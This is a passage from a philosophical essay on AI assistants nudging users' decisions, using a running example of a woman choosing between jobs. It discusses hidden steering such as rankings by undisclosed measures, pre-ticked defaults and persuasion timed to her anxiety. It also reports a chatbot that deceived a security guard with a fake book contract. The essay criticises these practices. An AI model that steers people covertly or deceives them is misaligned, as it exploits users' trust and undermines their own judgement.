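He doesn't conclude that nudging is always wrong. Suppose a man raises the subject of holidays with his partner only after a good dinner, because she agrees to more then. The man probably owes it to her not to bypass her reasoning altogether, but he can still smile when he brings it up. What people owe one another depends on their relationship. Nora relies on her assistant to act for her, so its makers owe her more than a cafeteria owes its customers.

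One might object that Enoch's view gives the owner a reason to put the bacon at eye level, so that resisting it would be entirely Enoch's achievement. Enoch replies that autonomy is usually not something to aim at directly, and that other reasons can outweigh it. This reply seems sufficient in the lunch case.

### Nudging at the scale of AI

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) thinks people will need AI to cope with the number of decisions they face, and may become ineffective without it. But he worries that if AI systems frame all these decisions, people's priorities will come less and less from themselves.

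Sunstein usually defends nudges by arguing that they are inevitable, because something has to be at the top of a list and a form has to have some default. Koralus answers that an arrangement can exist without anyone having planned it, as with the streets of many old towns, which grew up gradually. An employer can ask staff in neutral words to choose a pension. Koralus adds that strong framing effects are hard to find, and that Maier and colleagues (2022), after correcting for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish mostly successes), found no evidence that nudges work. That finding weakens fears about nudges as well as hopes for them. But it concerns nudges aimed at whole groups, and an AI system that could try many arrangements on one person might find the few that work on her.

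His best objection is that the public can't easily supervise personalised nudges. People can argue about whether a warning printed on every bottle should be there, but if Nora and her neighbour get different warnings at different moments, neither knows what the other saw. A general notice that an assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be as useless as a cookie banner. Sunstein says that officials owe citizens transparency, so he can't dismiss the objection as resting on different values.

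Koralus also suspects that most people would not buy an assistant that showed them gruesome pictures whenever they wanted a soft drink, so engines of this kind would need central control. That conclusion is hasty, since people do buy tools to restrain themselves, as Danaher did with the app that blocked his other apps. But Danaher could choose what the app blocked, which he couldn't have done if a ministry had designed it.

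Central control is also dangerous because the world may change. Default pensions often invest in index funds, which hold shares in many listed companies. Koralus imagines privately owned AI companies, whose shares these funds don't hold, coming to take most of the economy's profits. People who had never had to think about their pensions would be badly placed to notice. He doesn't predict this, but the example shows why he cares about people's ability to adapt as well as the quality of today's default.

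### An assistant that asks questions

Koralus wants to replace choice engines with assistants that work like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure the student has faced the main questions, so that he can defend to himself whatever view he reaches, but she doesn't try to convert him to one. Koralus counts a change of mind as a person's own if it helps them towards judgements they would keep, by their own standards, when faced with a suitable range of questions.

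He gives the example of a man in a hurry who opens a food delivery app. Left alone, the man would order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and he would make the same choice if he thought about it for an hour. He sees a banner with the question "Have you seen what is most popular in your area today?" He orders that instead for fear of missing out, a reason he wouldn't endorse later.

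The banner is also a question, so asking questions isn't enough to avoid steering. If Nora's assistant asks how often she would see her parents but never asks what she would regret not trying, it steers her as effectively as a ranked list would. Koralus accepts this and says the system must itself be trying to get at the truth. He also wants users to own and control their assistants, their conversations to be private, and rival suppliers to compete. These conditions would reduce the motive to mislead Nora, but she would still have trouble telling whether her assistant was helping her think or steering her toward a choice. Koralus reports no trial of this design.

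He cites a 2024 paper by Thomas Costello and colleagues as an early sign that AI can change people's views without undermining their autonomy. In the study, conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. It is encouraging that people will listen to a machine about this. But a lasting change of mind doesn't show that the person reached it through their own judgment, and a system that can talk people out of a false belief may be able to talk them into one.

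### Paths that feel chosen

Questions may help less when a person doesn't yet know what she wants. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) borrows the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. To opt is to make a big decision that will change you and that you can't easily reverse, knowing that you are giving up another life. As Ji uses Ullmann-Margalit's terms, a person converts when she is pushed into a new outlook without a real say, and drifts when she gets there by small steps without noticing. Ji calls it an illusion of opting when someone converts or drifts but seems, even to herself, to have opted.

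One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to be negotiating a contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and sent him to a real address to meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

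The chatbot deceived the guard, so his case doesn't show what is wrong with steering that involves no lies. Ji's other example is a student who picks computer science because AI makes it look valuable, then finds that AI has reorganised the junior jobs. But nobody seems to have steered the student, and any boom can have this effect.

Nora's case fits the idea better. She has never lived abroad, and doing so might change what she cares about. If the assistant gives the local job a 91% match and the foreign one 64%, the figures may be a fair estimate of whether she would get through her first year in each, but they don't measure what she would come to value in a new country. If she accepts the local job that evening, she will remember choosing it, even though she never visited the foreign city, talked to anyone who had moved there, or had time to change her mind. Ji argues that this can happen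 even when a person sees plenty of options and feels no pressure.

Parents and teachers also push people towards futures they don't yet understand. Ji accepts this but thinks AI differs because it can turn a vague wish into a finished plan before the person has tested it. This is plausible, but Ji offers no measure of how often it happens. Measuring it would be hard, since people who drifted may report the same thing as people who opted. The account also doesn't imply that Nora will be unhappy, because a life someone drifts into can turn out well.

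Ji proposes three remedies. Assistants should make clear what they can't predict and which values their rankings assume. Their guidance should suit people's circumstances, because someone with little money and few people to ask may treat a recommendation as the only guidance available. Institutions should keep records of what a system assumed, and give people a second chance when its advice has led them wrong. Making clear what a ranking leaves out would take very little effort, but second chances would take much more, and Ji doesn't say how far institutions must go to restore an option that someone gave up years ago.

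### What steering leaves of the value of choosing

Steering a choice affects Scanlon's three kinds of value differently. Instrumental value can survive and even grow. Suppose, with invented figures, that Nora alone picks what suits her 70 times in 100, while the assistant's top suggestion suits her 85 times. If she checks each suggestion and corrects 6 of the 15 mistakes without rejecting any good ones, she gets 91 good results, 6 more than if the assistant decided for her. If she stops checking and accepts every suggestion, having the choice adds nothing to her results, although she can still refuse.

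All this holds only if the AI steers her for her own benefit. If a recruitment agency pays to have its jobs listed first, the first suggestion might suit her only 60 times in 100. She would then do better choosing by herself, but she may not find out, because she doesn't see how the other jobs would have gone.

Representative value shrinks as the steering gets stronger. If 95 people in 100 keep a default, Nora's choice to keep it expresses very little about her, while overriding it expresses a good deal. Persuasion by argument does less damage than a default, because she can weigh the reasons and make them her own, as Scanlon did with his critics' advice. But if she took the local job because the assistant had picked a moment when she was anxious about her father, her decision would still express her love for him, but not her considered view of how to balance that love against her career.

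Personalised steering can undermine the symbolic value of choice, though this seems the safest of the three values because nobody has taken the choice away. If Nora has to click through three warnings before she can buy shares and her colleague buys them with one click, the system has marked her as someone who can't be trusted with money. Steering everyone alike needn't insult anyone, just as a general seat-belt law doesn't. Sunstein's tailoring lacks that protection because its purpose is to find the people who choose badly and treat them differently. Nora could avoid the insult by asking for the warnings herself.

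### Open and hidden steering

Much of what is wrong with steering depends on whether the person knows about it. The assistant can use each of its four methods openly or covertly.

| Method | Open | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Gives its reasons for the five jobs and a link to the other fifty-five | Presents the five as though there were no others |
| Ordering | Ranks by distance, and lets her rank by pay instead | Ranks by a measure she doesn't know about |
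| Setting a default | Tells her on Monday what it will send on Friday | Puts the acceptance in a long form with the box already ticked |
| Persuading | Argues for the local job and admits that it favours it | Waits until she is worried about her father |

Enoch thinks open nudges still fall short of full autonomy. If a cafeteria puts up a sign saying that it has placed the salads at eye level, their position partly explains why people eat them. But the diner's decision to go in explains it too, so less autonomy is lost than with a hidden nudge. He doubts that nudges people know about and agree to are usually wrong.

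Openness also gives people the chance to object, which Martin didn't have while he slept. Nora can tell the assistant to stop ranking jobs by distance only if she knows it ranks them that way.

The notice has to be specific to be useful. A line in the terms of service about "personalised suggestions" would not explain to Nora why the job abroad was on the fourth page. It would help her much more to read, next to the list, that the assistant put jobs near her parents first because she mentioned their health in March. She could then reply that her brother has since moved in with them.

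An assistant that told Nora it had waited until she was worried before raising the subject would probably fail to persuade her, and she would be right to be angry. This suggests a rough test for designers. If a way of influencing Nora works only as long as she doesn't know about it, it almost certainly wrongs her, because she relies on the assistant to act for her. Passing the test isn't enough, though, since even an openly disclosed default can decide for someone who is too busy to read the message on Monday. For decisions about a job or a marriage, the assistant should set no default and wait for her to answer.
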